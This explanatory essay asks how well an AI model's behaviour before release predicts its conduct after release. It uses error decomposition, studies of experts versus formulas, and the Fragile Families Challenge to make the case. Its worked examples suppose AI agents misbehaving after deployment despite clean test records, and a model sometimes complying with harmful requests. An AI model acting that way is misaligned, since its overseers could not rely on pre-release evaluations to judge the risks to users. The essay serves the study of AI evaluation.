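# How far can an AI model's future conduct be predicted from its outward behaviour?

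## What does it mean for a prediction error to be irreducible?

Large language models are the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Before a company releases a new one, its staff test the model by asking it questions, giving it tasks and trying to provoke it into doing harm. They use the results to predict how it will behave after release, and to decide whether to release it and with what safeguards. If the model declined every request for help with a cyberattack during testing, the developer would like to conclude that it will decline such requests from the public too.

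It is an open question how far a model's outward behaviour can predict its future conduct. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what models report about their own conduct, calls behavioural tests the standard tool but notes that they cover only a small fraction of the settings a released model may meet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use. Better tests would narrow this gap, but some error may remain however well anyone analyses the results. Statisticians call such error irreducible, though it is irreducible only relative to choices the forecaster makes.

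### How a language model produces an output

A language model is a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple units that loosely resemble brain cells. The strengths of the connections between units are called weights. During training, the network processes enormous amounts of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network's predictions are wrong. Developers then refine the model, for example by rewarding outputs they want and penalising those they don't. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as rules. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' inner workings, that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

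When a user sends a message, software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each of the model's layers in turn updates these lists. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other tokens, a second step transforms each token's numbers separately, and the layer adds both results to the token's list. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. The model uses the last activations to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token.

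Developers can limit which tokens can be drawn. In top-p sampling, the software considers only the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. As long as more than one token remains possible, the same model can give different answers to the same input. Suppose that, for some harmful request, the model starts to refuse with probability 0.97 and starts to comply with probability 0.03. About three in a hundred users who send the request will get compliance, although the computation up to that first token was the same for all of them. A tester who tries the request once has a 97% chance of seeing a refusal, and one who tries it 20 times still has about a 54% chance of seeing only refusals.

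Many current models also write out step-by-step working, called reasoning text or a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers turn models into agents by connecting them to tools such as a web browser, a memory or a computer, so that the output can be an action like sending an email or deleting a file.

### What a tester can see

A behavioural evaluation judges a model only by its outputs and actions. Barez and colleagues write the model as a function $f_\theta$ from inputs to outputs, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The tester sees the pairs $(x, f_\theta(x))$ for the inputs $x$ in some finite test set and has to infer anything about other inputs. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), a theoretical paper on what such tests can establish, likewise argues that a well-designed evaluation can find concrete failures and put bounds on how often they occur, but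 that its measurements are specific to the test conditions.

To predict behaviour in deployment, meaning use by real users after release, from the test, the developer has to assume that behaviour carries over. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, calls the property that would justify this assumption "evaluability". A model has it to the extent that people can trust evaluations before release to generalise to the real world.

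Besides its outputs, a model's reasoning text, activations and weights are also evidence about it. Reasoning text is richer than a bare answer because it may contain a plan or a motive, but the model generates it token by token, like everything else it writes, and nothing in that process guarantees that the text accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Activations are closer to the computation itself, but they are specific to one input. The weights stay the same for every input until the developer updates the model. Together with the sampling rules, they fix the probability of every possible output for every possible input, including inputs that nobody has tried. But they consist of billions of numbers, and usually the only dependable way to learn what they imply for a given input is to run the model on it.

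Auditors sort these kinds of evidence by the access each requires. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes black-box access, which lets an auditor query a system and observe its outputs, from white-box access, which adds the weights and activations. An auditor with "outside-the-box" access may also see code, documentation, training data and the company's own test results. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, that most third-party assessments today rely on public information and publicly accessible products.

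### Features, outcome and time horizon

We can't answer "Can anyone predict what this model will do?" until we specify the prediction task. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024), a sociology paper on why children's school grades are so hard to forecast, usefully defines a prediction task by four parts. The features are the facts available about a case when someone makes the prediction, and the outcome is a later fact. The time horizon is the time between the last observation of the features and the outcome. The training sample is the set of past cases from which the forecaster learns how features and outcomes are related.

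For an AI model, the features might be its results on 5,000 test prompts, and the outcome whether it leaks a customer's data during its first month in use. The training sample would consist of earlier models whose test results and later conduct were both recorded. Such samples are small. Features can also be non-behavioural, such as a measurement of the model's activations, if the forecaster has it before making the forecast.

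The same subject can be easy or hard to predict, depending on the outcome and the time horizon. Yan and Rahal (2024) point out in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that it is easier to forecast someone's vote in the next election than in the third election from now, and that predicting whether someone will have a child is a different problem from predicting when. Forecasts about AI models can fail even over a short horizon, because developers adjust the model and the software around it, and users find new uses for it. Brundage and colleagues warn that these changes can make an accurate audit finding misleading within days or weeks.

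### Splitting the error in two

We can measure how wrong a forecast is by squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, the forecast is a probability, and "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. If the forecast is 0.8 and the event happens, the error is 0.2 and the squared error is 0.04. The expected squared error is the average squared error over all the cases that might come up.

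Now consider all the cases that have exactly the same values on every feature. Lundberg and colleagues call them observationally identical. A fixed forecasting rule has to give all of them the same number, since it has nothing by which to tell them apart. The number that makes the expected squared error smallest is the group's average outcome. So a forecast for an individual can go wrong in two ways: the individual may be far from the group's average, or the forecast may be. In symbols, with $X$ for the features, $Y$ for the outcome and $\hat f(X)$ for the forecast:

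$$\underbrace{E\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big]}_{\text{expected squared error}} = \underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]}_{\text{irreducible error}} + \underbrace{E\big[(\hat f(X)-E[Y\mid X])^2\big]}_{\text{learning error}}$$

Here $E$ means an average, $E[Y\mid X]$ is the average outcome among cases with the same features, and $\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)$ is the variance of those outcomes, or their average squared distance from $E[Y\mid X]$.

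The proof is short. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, the preprint of the same study, start from $Y-\hat f(X)$ and both subtract and add the group average, which changes nothing:

$$Y-\hat f(X) = \big(Y-E[Y\mid X]\big) + \big(E[Y\mid X]-\hat f(X)\big)$$

Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each bracket plus twice their product. The two squares are the two terms of the decomposition. The product averages out to zero: within a group of identical cases the second bracket is a constant, while the first is positive for some cases and negative for others, in amounts that exactly cancel. (This requires that the forecaster did not use the new cases to build the rule.)

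The irreducible term does not contain the forecast $\hat f$, so a better algorithm, a wiser expert or more past cases cannot change it. They can only reduce the learning error, which is the extra error from using a rule worse than the best possible one. The irreducible error can change only if the features or the outcome being predicted are changed.

### One hundred agents

Suppose 100 AI agents have identical test records and 30 of them misbehave after release, which matches the true long-run rate for agents with this record. The best forecast of each agent's probability of misbehaving is then 0.3. This forecast is off by 0.7 for the 30 that misbehave, a squared error of 0.49, and by 0.3 for the other 70, a squared error of 0.09. The average squared error is $0.3 \times 0.49 + 0.7 \times 0.09 = 0.21$, all of which is irreducible given the test record.

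A more anxious forecaster says 0.5 for every agent, so each forecast is off by 0.5 and the squared error is 0.25. This exceeds the irreducible error of 0.21 by 0.04, which is learning error and equals the squared distance between 0.5 and the true rate of 0.3. An optimist who says 0 for every agent is right about 70 agents out of 100 but has a higher squared error, 0.30, because squared error penalizes misplaced certainty heavily.

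Now suppose we also learn whether each agent's operator has connected it to a payment system. Fifty agents are connected, and 25 of them misbehave. Of the 50 that aren't, 5 misbehave. The best forecasts become 0.5 for the connected agents and 0.1 for the rest. The variance is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ for the connected agents and $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$ for the rest, so the irreducible error falls to the average of the two, 0.17.

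Researchers usually convert such figures to held-out R², which is easier to compare across tasks. It is one minus the ratio of a rule's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average, computed on cases that were set aside while the rule was built. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Negative scores, which are worse than guessing the average, are not rare.

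| Information and forecast | Irreducible error | Learning error | Total | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test record only, forecast 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Test record only, forecast 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| Test record only, forecast 0 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 | −0.43 |
| Record and new feature, forecasts 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Record and new feature, forecasts 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.33 | −0.57 |

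How useful an R² of 0.19 is depends on what the forecast is for. (It happens to be the best score that any team achieved for school grades in the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest in predicting children's lives.) A developer who can monitor only half the agents would pick the half with the payment connection and have 25 of the 30 offenders under watch, compared with an average of 15 if the half were picked at random. But for a developer who wants to know whether one particular agent in that half will misbehave, the forecast is now 0.5, which is less certain than the 0.3 forecast made before taking the payment connection into account.

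Other studies report a correlation, written $r$, which measures how closely forecasts and outcomes rise and fall together, from −1 to +1. With forecasts of 0.5 and 0.1, the correlation is 0.44. When forecasts match the true group averages, as they do here, squaring $r$ gives R², which is 0.19. The same performance can therefore look respectable or poor depending on which number a paper reports. Correlation also stays the same when every forecast is too high or too low by the same amount. In the last row of the table, the forecast for every agent is 0.4 too high and R² is very bad, but the correlation is still 0.44. A high $r$ can therefore show that a test ranks models roughly correctly by risk, but not how much misbehaviour to expect from any of them.

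### What one more feature can do

The payment connection lowered the irreducible error. Could some other feature have raised it? It could not, and the reason is a standard result in probability called the law of total variance. Write $Z$ for the new feature. Then

$$E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big] = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X,Z)\big] + E\big[\mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y\mid X,Z]\,\big|\,X\big)\big]$$

The left side is the irreducible error before anyone knows $Z$, and the first term on the right is the irreducible error once $Z$ is known. The second term measures how far apart the averages of the groups separated by $Z$ are. It is a variance, so it cannot be negative. In the example, 0.21 = 0.17 + 0.04, where the 0.04 comes from two groups whose rates each differ by 0.2 from the overall rate of 0.3.

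If the new feature is whether a serial number's last digit is odd or even, both halves presumably misbehave at a rate of 0.3, so the second term is zero and the irreducible error stays at 0.21. If the feature perfectly separates the 30 that misbehave from the other 70, the irreducible error drops to zero. Any feature, whether it comes from a longer test, a document or a reading of the model's activations, leaves the irreducible error between zero and 0.21, so internal access can lower it or leave it unchanged.

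The law guarantees only that additional features do not raise irreducible error on average. Error can still grow for some cases, as it did for the agents with the payment connection, and the law does not cover learning error. Lundberg and colleagues stress this when they explain why "more data" may not fix bad predictions, as is commonly hoped. More cases reduce only learning error. More features can reduce irreducible error but may increase learning error, because the number of possible combinations multiplies and fewer past cases match each one. Suppose the developer has to estimate the rate of 0.3 from 100 earlier agents. The expected learning error is then $0.21/100$, or about 0.002. Splitting those agents by a useless yes-or-no feature leaves irreducible error unchanged but halves the number in each group, which doubles the learning error. After five such splits, each group holds about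 three agents and the learning error is near 0.07.

Researchers cannot measure the irreducible error of a real task directly, because they observe only the total error. The error of the best rule found so far gives an upper limit, since the irreducible part cannot exceed the total. If that error is high, the features may be uninformative, or no one may have found out how to use them yet.

Yan and Rahal think the word "irreducible" is misleading here. They reserve it for inherent randomness, which they call aleatoric error, and class all error from missing knowledge as epistemic and in principle removable. They argue that outcomes that look unpredictable from today's data may be trivial to predict in future. Their warning is fair, but it conflicts less with the sociologists' usage than it seems to. Better measurement would remove two of the three sources of irreducible error that Lundberg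 and colleagues list, namely unmeasured features and features measured too coarsely. Only the third, events between the observation and the outcome, can't be measured when the forecast is made. The sociologists' relative meaning is also more practical because, as Yan and Rahal admit, no one can measure how much inherent randomness is left.

The error caused by a language model's apparently inherent randomness is irreducible for some predictors but not for others. The software picks each token at random, usually with a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Someone with the weights, the full input and the seed could in principle compute the model's reply in advance, with no error from sampling, although small numerical differences between machines can make the result differ in practice. A tester who has only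 the record of past replies cannot remove that error by analysing the record further.

Predicting a different outcome can change the error even more than adding a feature. For the agents with identical records, a forecaster could predict what share of the next 1,000 will misbehave, instead of which ones. If the agents behave independently, the variance of that share is $0.21/1000$, and a forecast of 30% will typically miss by about one and a half percentage points, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about any agent. But if all 1,000 agents run on the same model, one software update or one trick that spreads among users can change the behaviour of all of them at once, and then the individual errors no longer cancel.

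## How well do experts and formulas predict what people will do?

The irreducible error of a real task can't be observed directly, but a long run of attempts at prediction can show how low the total error tends to get. The longest such run is of predictions about people. Since the 1920s, psychologists and sociologists have forecast which prisoners will break parole, which students will do well and which patients will recover, and then checked whether they were right. Much of this research compares the judgments of experienced people who study a record with the results of applying a fixed rule to it. A developer could use either method to predict an AI model's conduct from its test results.

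### Meehl's question

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether clinical or actuarial prediction is more accurate when both use the same facts. In clinical prediction, someone reviews the facts of a case, perhaps discusses them with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion using their own judgment, as psychiatrists and parole boards usually do. Actuarial prediction applies a fixed rule based on recorded frequencies, such as an insurer's mortality table or an equation fitted to past cases.

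The comparison between experts and formulas is about how to combine facts, not where they come from. A psychiatrist's impression of a patient can go into a formula if someone records it as a rating. In an early study of electroshock therapy, which Grove and Meehl (1996) describe in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, the formula's 30 inputs included ratings of whether a patient's character was more "anal" or "oral". Meehl also limited the comparison to predictions with a short list of possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. Recht (2025) points out in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that Meehl thought clinicians indispensable for open-ended problems.

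Meehl proposed rules for a fair comparison between experts and formulas. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, consider two of them the most important, one of which is that both methods should use exactly the same data. If a doctor has examined the patient and the formula uses only laboratory results, the doctor may predict better just because the examination was informative.

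The other is that the formula must not get credit for fitting chance patterns in the cases used to build it. This effect can be large. In linear regression, the most common kind of formula, each predictor gets a weight and the forecast is the weighted sum. If a researcher fits $k$ useless predictors to $n$ cases, the regression will on average appear to explain a share $k/(n-1)$ of the variation in the outcome. This share is called R². Twenty useless predictors and 101 cases therefore produce an apparent R² of about 0.20, although on new cases the formula would do no better than guessing the average, and probably worse. Researchers avoid this by testing the formula on new cases, by giving every predictor the same weight so that there are no weights to fit, or by using so many cases that chance has little effect.

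Many studies don't give the clinician and the formula the same data, and in nearly all of these the clinician gets more. In most of the studies that Grove and Meehl reviewed, the clinician had all the formula's data and more, and the formula never had more than the clinician. The extra data makes a study hard to interpret when the clinician predicts better, but strengthens the evidence when the formula does.

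### Parolees, profiles and biopsy slides

In the earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl know of, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 people on parole from three Illinois prisons. (Meehl's book gives the number as 1,000, apparently by mistake, and that figure is still repeated.) Burgess's formula scored each prisoner by counting how many of 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and previous offences, were favourable. Recht reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

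Recht gives figures for two prison psychiatrists who made their own forecasts for the same prisoners. When they expected a man to keep to his parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 86% for Burgess's tally with a cut-off at ten favourable factors. When they expected a violation, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 51% for the tally. Grove and Meehl's summary is a little different, with the psychiatrists slightly better than the tally at predicting successes and much worse at predicting failures. In both accounts the psychiatrists had an easier task, because they left a sizable fraction of the prisoners undecided while the tally covered everyone. The tally was also poor at predicting violations, since about half the men it marked as likely violators did not violate their parole.

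Lewis Goldberg's 1965 study, *Diagnosticians versus Diagnostic Signs*, is a cleaner test because the judges and the formula had identical information, though it tested diagnosis rather than forecasting. The judges classified patients as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long true-or-false questionnaire. Goldberg's rule adds three of the scores, subtracts two others and classifies the patient as psychotic if the result reaches a threshold. The rule was correct for 70% of 861 profiles. The 29 judges averaged 62%, and the best of them reached 67%.

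Leli and Filskov (1984) asked clinicians to identify progressive brain dysfunction from the results of intelligence tests. A rule derived from one set of patients classified 83% of a new set correctly. Inexperienced clinicians who worked from the same results classified 63% correctly, and experienced ones 58%. Grove and Meehl also found, across the whole literature, that years of training and years on the job made little difference to how clinicians compared with formulas.

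Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, which Dawes and colleagues summarise, helps to explain how experts lose accuracy. Pathologists examined biopsy slides from patients with this cancer, which had until then been fatal. They rated each slide on nine features they thought relevant, and also rated its overall severity. The overall ratings had very little relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the same pathologists' nine ratings did predict survival, though only modestly. The pathologists had noticed things that mattered but failed to use them in their overall ratings. This is learning error, and the formula removed some of it by combining the ratings better.

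To find the reason, psychologists have split judgments into three parts. The first is what a weighted sum of the facts can reproduce. The second is whatever else the judge does consistently, which would include any talent for spotting unusual patterns. The third is inconsistency, where the judge weighs the same facts differently from one case to the next. According to Dawes and colleagues, studies consistently find that only the first part is related to the outcome. Researchers can therefore fit a formula to an expert's past judgments, and it will usually predict better than the expert because it applies the same weights every time. The facts that predict something like reoffending tend to go together, so the exact weights matter little as long as each has the right sign, and Burgess could simply count facts instead of weighting them.

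### Pooling the studies

The result of any single study might be due to chance, so researchers have combined many studies in meta-analyses, which put their results on a common scale. The best known covers 136 studies of human behaviour and health, with 617 separate comparisons. Grove and Meehl represented each study by the median difference between its clinical and its mechanical predictions (a "mechanical" method is any fixed procedure, whether or not it rests on frequencies). They counted a study as a tie unless the difference was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct, or between correlations of .50 and .57. The formula did better in 64 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and the other 64 were ties. The eight studies that favoured clinicians had no subject or profession in common, and Grove and Meehl attributed them to a combination of chance and the clinicians'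 extra information.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the full report on the same project, found mechanical methods about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Recht reports that of 48 comparisons in a review of mental health practitioners' predictions (Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 2006), 52% favoured statistical methods, 38% were about equal and 10% favoured the practitioners.

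These percentages depend on several choices by the analyst. The share of wins falls as the margin for a tie gets wider. It also matters whether the analyst counts studies or single comparisons, because one study can supply a great many comparisons. Goldberg's paper tested so many formulas against two kinds of judges that it was almost solely responsible for one of Grove and Meehl's secondary findings, an apparent advantage for formulas in which one fact changes the effect of another. The reviews also include different evidence. Ægisdóttir's 48 comparisons came from the studies that met the strictest criteria and concerned statistical formulas, while Grove's team accepted any mechanical procedure, even a single cut-off on a single score. Given these differences, little can be concluded from the gap between 47% and 52%. In all of these analyses, though, clinicians rarely do better than the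 formula.

Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, pooled 31 studies with 45,673 risk judgments and likewise found the tools significantly more accurate than unstructured judgments for violent, sexual and general offending.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) compared formulas for selecting job and university applicants with experts who knew the jobs and organisations concerned. The table gives the average correlations between predictions and outcomes from its 17 studies, and the squares of those correlations.

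| Outcome | Formula, r | Experts, r | Formula, r² | Experts, r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 | .19 | .08 |
| Promotion and advancement | .42 | .36 | .18 | .13 |
| Performance in training | .31 | .16 | .10 | .03 |
| University grades | .58 | .48 | .34 | .23 |
| Other academic success | .47 | .46 | .22 | .21 |

When Kuncel and colleagues applied the most severe correction for overfitting, the formulas' advantage over the experts disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though the experts did not predict either one better than the formulas did.

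### The better method is often wrong too

Formulas mostly don't predict behaviour well, though someone who reads only the tallies could think they do. A correlation of .44 with job performance corresponds to an R² of at most 0.19, which leaves about four fifths of the variation between employees unexplained. In most of the studies that Dawes and colleagues discuss, even the best models reach correlations of only .3 or .4, which means they explain 9% to 16% of the variation.

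In a 1982 study of parole in Pennsylvania by John Carroll and others, a formula predicted parolees' conduct better than experts did, but still poorly. Interviewers rated prisoners on how well they would do under supervision and how likely they were to commit further crimes. The parole board followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one of 743 cases and released about 85% of the prisoners. About a quarter of those released failed within a year. None of the interviewers' ratings correlated with any of the outcomes at more than .06. A formula based on type of offence, number of convictions, and breaches of prison rules in the last year had a correlation of .22. Squared, that is about 0.05, so the formula's predictions would have had about 5% less squared error than assigning every parolee the same average risk.

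Some of this low accuracy comes from how researchers have to collect the data. They can follow only the prisoners whom the board releases, and the interviewers may have kept the most obviously dangerous ones in prison. Dawes and colleagues have little patience for this defence of the interviewers, because critics have to invent a new excuse of this kind for every study and rarely offer evidence for it. Still, the missing data are a good reason not to treat .22 as the limit of what anyone could predict about prisoners in general. Kuncel and colleagues likewise warn that their correlations are probably too low, because employers observe the performance only of people they hire and measure it unreliably. Crime records are worse, because most offences never enter them, and a correct forecast of an offence looks wrong if the record missed it.

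Suicide is harder to predict than any of these. *Meta-analysis of longitudinal cohort studies of suicide risk assessment among psychiatric patients* (Large and colleagues, 2016) combined 37 studies that had sorted patients into high-risk and lower-risk groups and then followed them. The odds of suicide were 4.84 times as high in the high-risk groups. If 1% of the lower-risk patients died by suicide during the study, the rate among the high-risk patients would be about 4.7%, so more than 95 in every 100 patients labelled high-risk would not die by suicide. The classification therefore identifies groups with higher suicide rates, but it gives very little information about any one patient. The meta-analysis also found no improvement in the results over time.

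Dawes and colleagues think much of the remaining error is unavoidable for both formulas and clinicians. For example, it may matter a great deal which old friends a parolee runs into in the first few days after release, but nobody can know that at the time of the parole hearing.

### Does the scoring decide the winner?

Recht, a computer scientist, accepts the evidence that statistical rules predict more accurately than intuition, but he thinks it should surprise no one. In his view, the rules are more accurate "almost by definition" once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average score.

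His argument starts with $N$ people. Person $i$ has a record $x_i$ and an outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster makes a prediction $p_i$, and a scoring function $S(p_i, y_i)$ says how bad that prediction was. The forecaster's average score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i S(p_i, y_i)$$

Under Meehl's rules, people with the same record must again get the same prediction, so we can sort the sum by record. If $n_x$ people have the record $x$ and the event happens to a fraction $q_x$ of them, the average score becomes

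$$\sum_x \frac{n_x}{N}\Big[q_x\,S(p(x),1) + (1-q_x)\,S(p(x),0)\Big]$$

The forecaster can minimise each bracket separately, and the only fact about the world in a bracket is $q_x$, the frequency of the event among people with record $x$. So for any scoring function, the best prediction depends only on $q_x$. For squared error, the best prediction is $q_x$ itself, the group average from the decomposition of error. If the score counts only right and wrong calls, the best prediction is the more common outcome in the group.

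If 30% of a group of prisoners with identical records will reoffend, a rule that predicts "no" for all of them is right 70% of the time. A judge who has only the records to go on, but predicts that the three in ten who seem dangerous will reoffend, is right about $0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 58\%$ of the time. The judge is 12 percentage points less accurate because of trying to tell identical cases apart. Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" for the general phenomenon that the choice of metric already determines which procedure is best.

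The algebra is right, but it proves less than "almost by definition" suggests. It shows that the best possible prediction from a record is a function of frequencies, but not that any particular formula comes close to that prediction. Recht lists ways a formula can fall short: it may use too few facts or too many, values may be missing, and the population may change until the old frequencies no longer apply. More importantly, the argument covers only judges who know nothing beyond the record. In most of the studies that Grove and Meehl pooled, the judges had information that the formula didn't use, and Recht's equations don't rule out such judges being more accurate. The studies found that they seldom were, which is a fact about people that the algebra alone could not have established.

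Recht's other complaint is that averages leave things out. A patient cares more about their own case than about the clinic's success rate, and a doctor or trial judge may weigh benefits that the score doesn't include. This is a serious objection to letting a formula make decisions, but a weaker one to using it to forecast, because it is hard to see how to compare forecasters except by how often and how badly they miss. Meehl ended his 1954 book on that point. He wrote that "always the actuary will have the final word", because even when a clinician feels surer than usual about a case, someone has to check how often such feelings turn out to be right.

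### The broken leg

Meehl also supplied the best-known example against his own position. In it, a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but the researcher then learns that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is immobilised in a hip cast. It would be foolish to keep the 84% estimate. Broken legs are too rare for anyone to have included them in the formula, but a human immediately sees what one means for the prediction. There are also many different kinds of rare fact, so together they could affect a sizable number of cases. This seems to support letting experts overrule the formula.

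Grove and Meehl answer with arithmetic. When the expert and the formula agree, they are right or wrong together, so any difference in accuracy has to come from the cases where they disagree. For a yes-or-no outcome, exactly one of them is right in each of those cases. If they disagree on a share $d$ of all cases and the expert is right in a share $h$ of the disagreements, then

$$\text{expert's accuracy} - \text{formula's accuracy} = d\,h - d\,(1-h) = d\,(2h-1)$$

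The difference is positive only if $h$ is above one half. Experts generally do no better than formulas and often do worse, so when they depart from the formula, they are generally right no more than half the time. In Goldberg's study the average judge was 8 percentage points less accurate than the rule. If that judge disagreed with the rule on a quarter of the profiles, the judge was right in only 34% of those cases. People remember the time they corrected the formula's mistake and forget the times they replaced its correct answer with a wrong one.

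This shows that judges do not generally improve predictions by disagreeing with the formula, but it does not show whether broken-leg overrides improve them. Grove and Meehl acknowledge this limit. Most disagreements may have nothing to do with special facts and may arise only because judges weigh the ordinary facts badly or inconsistently. A few excellent overrides could be hidden among them, and forbidding overrides would then make the judges' predictions worse. In 1996, Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement.

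More direct evidence comes from experiments in which judges saw the formula's answer and could accept or change it. When Goldberg gave experts his rule for the personality profiles, their judgments were still less accurate than the rule. Leli and Filskov's clinicians improved when they saw the rule's results, the inexperienced to 68% and the experienced to 75%, but both groups would have reached 83% by copying it.

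Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) tried the same thing with baseball, asking participants to pick the winners of the National League's Most Valuable Player award for the years from 1940 to 1961, excluding pitchers. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the candidate whose team finished higher in the standings had won 70% of the time. Always following this rule would have produced 14 correct answers. On average, participants who knew a lot about baseball and those who knew little both scored below 14. The knowledgeable group did worse, even though some of them probably remembered a few of the actual winners, and they reported using the rule less. Dawes and colleagues caution that researchers have run such experiments in only a few settings. The tasks also included few cases with a clear reason to override the rule, so the experiments are better evidence of how freely people override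 a rule than of how well they would do if they overrode it only for glaring exceptions.

Grove and Meehl suggest allowing experts to override a formula, but setting a high threshold for doing so. A broken leg meets it because anyone can check the cast and everyone knows that a person in a hip cast doesn't go out to the cinema. A parole officer's sense that a prisoner has "turned a corner" usually doesn't, because it is hard to verify that the change is real and no one knows how often such a change prevents a crime. If someone did know, it would be better to add that factor to the formula than to override it.

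### When theory can beat the table

Physicians have sometimes done better than a formula. In a 1989 study, specialists predicted which critically ill patients would survive more accurately than APACHE-II, a standard scoring system. But the specialists had examined the patients and taken their histories, so they had information that the system lacked. Dawes and colleagues note that a later version, APACHE-III, predicted survival better than physicians did. Cases like this are evidence for collecting more features, but they don't show that people are good at combining them.

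Dawes, Faust and Meehl allow a more fundamental exception in an earlier article, *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). A forecaster who can work out what will happen from its causes does not have to count past cases. Astronomers predict the next solar eclipse by measuring where the Sun, the Earth and the Moon are and calculating where they will be, not by checking how often eclipses have occurred on that date. This kind of prediction can be more accurate than any table of frequencies, and it can handle situations that have never occurred before. It requires access to the main causes, accurate measurements of them, and a well-tested theory that links them to the outcome precisely enough. The professor's broken leg is a small example that meets all three requirements.

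Predictions about people's lives rarely meet any of these conditions. Psychiatrists and parole officers do have theories, and they can often explain convincingly why someone relapsed or reoffended. But Dawes and colleagues argue that explaining an event is a different task from forecasting it. Someone who already knows that a man went back to crime can search his whole past for the causes, and will usually find a bad friendship or a lost job. A forecaster starts from the friendship and the lost job, and has to account for all the other men who had both and stayed out of trouble.

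## What did the Fragile Families Challenge show about predicting lives?

Many of the studies that compared experts with formulas are decades old, and their formulas combined at most a few dozen facts. Better data and methods might have produced much better predictions. In 2017, sociologists at Princeton University tested this with a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge. They gave hundreds of researchers an unusually detailed record of several thousand childhoods and let them use any method they liked, including modern machine learning.

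### One dataset, 160 teams

The records came from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers collected data at each child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They interviewed mothers and fathers, and later teachers and the children. They gave the children vocabulary and reading tests, measured their height and weight, and made notes on their homes and neighbourhoods. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) published the results of the Challenge in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. By then, social scientists had used the data in more than 750 journal articles.

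The organisers gave contestants 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age 9. Nearly three quarters of the entries were blank, partly because families had missed interviews and partly because many questions applied only to some families. Contestants had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's "grit" (perseverance), the household's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the child's main caregiver had lost a job, and whether that caregiver had taken part in job training.

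The contestants also received the age-15 outcomes for half of the families, to build their models. The organisers used another eighth of the families for a public leaderboard during the contest. They kept the outcomes of the remaining three eighths secret until the end, and used them to compute each team's held-out R². 160 teams made valid submissions. Because every team had the same data and task and was scored the same way, a poor result is hard to blame on one team's choice of method.

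Salganik and colleagues point out that this task was easier than a true forecast. The teams had training data that showed how half of the children had turned out. Someone making a forecast in the late 2000s, when the children were 9, would have had to learn from older children who had grown up under different conditions. They also would not have known how many caregivers would lose their jobs over the next six years. The teams could calculate that rate from the training data, so even always guessing the average used some information from the future.

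### The best of 160 was not very good

The best submissions reached an R² of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a paper on what such contests can establish, gives exact figures of 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for losing a job.

The grades ran from 1 to 4. Guessing the average for every child in the held-out families gives a typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) of about 0.65 grade points. The winning model, with an R² of 0.19, had a typical error of about 0.59, so using nine years of interviews, tests and home visits reduced the error by only about 0.06 grade points.

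The organisers also built a simple benchmark, a regression with four variables that an expert had picked. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured when the child was 9. The best submissions were only somewhat more accurate than this benchmark, and many others were less accurate.

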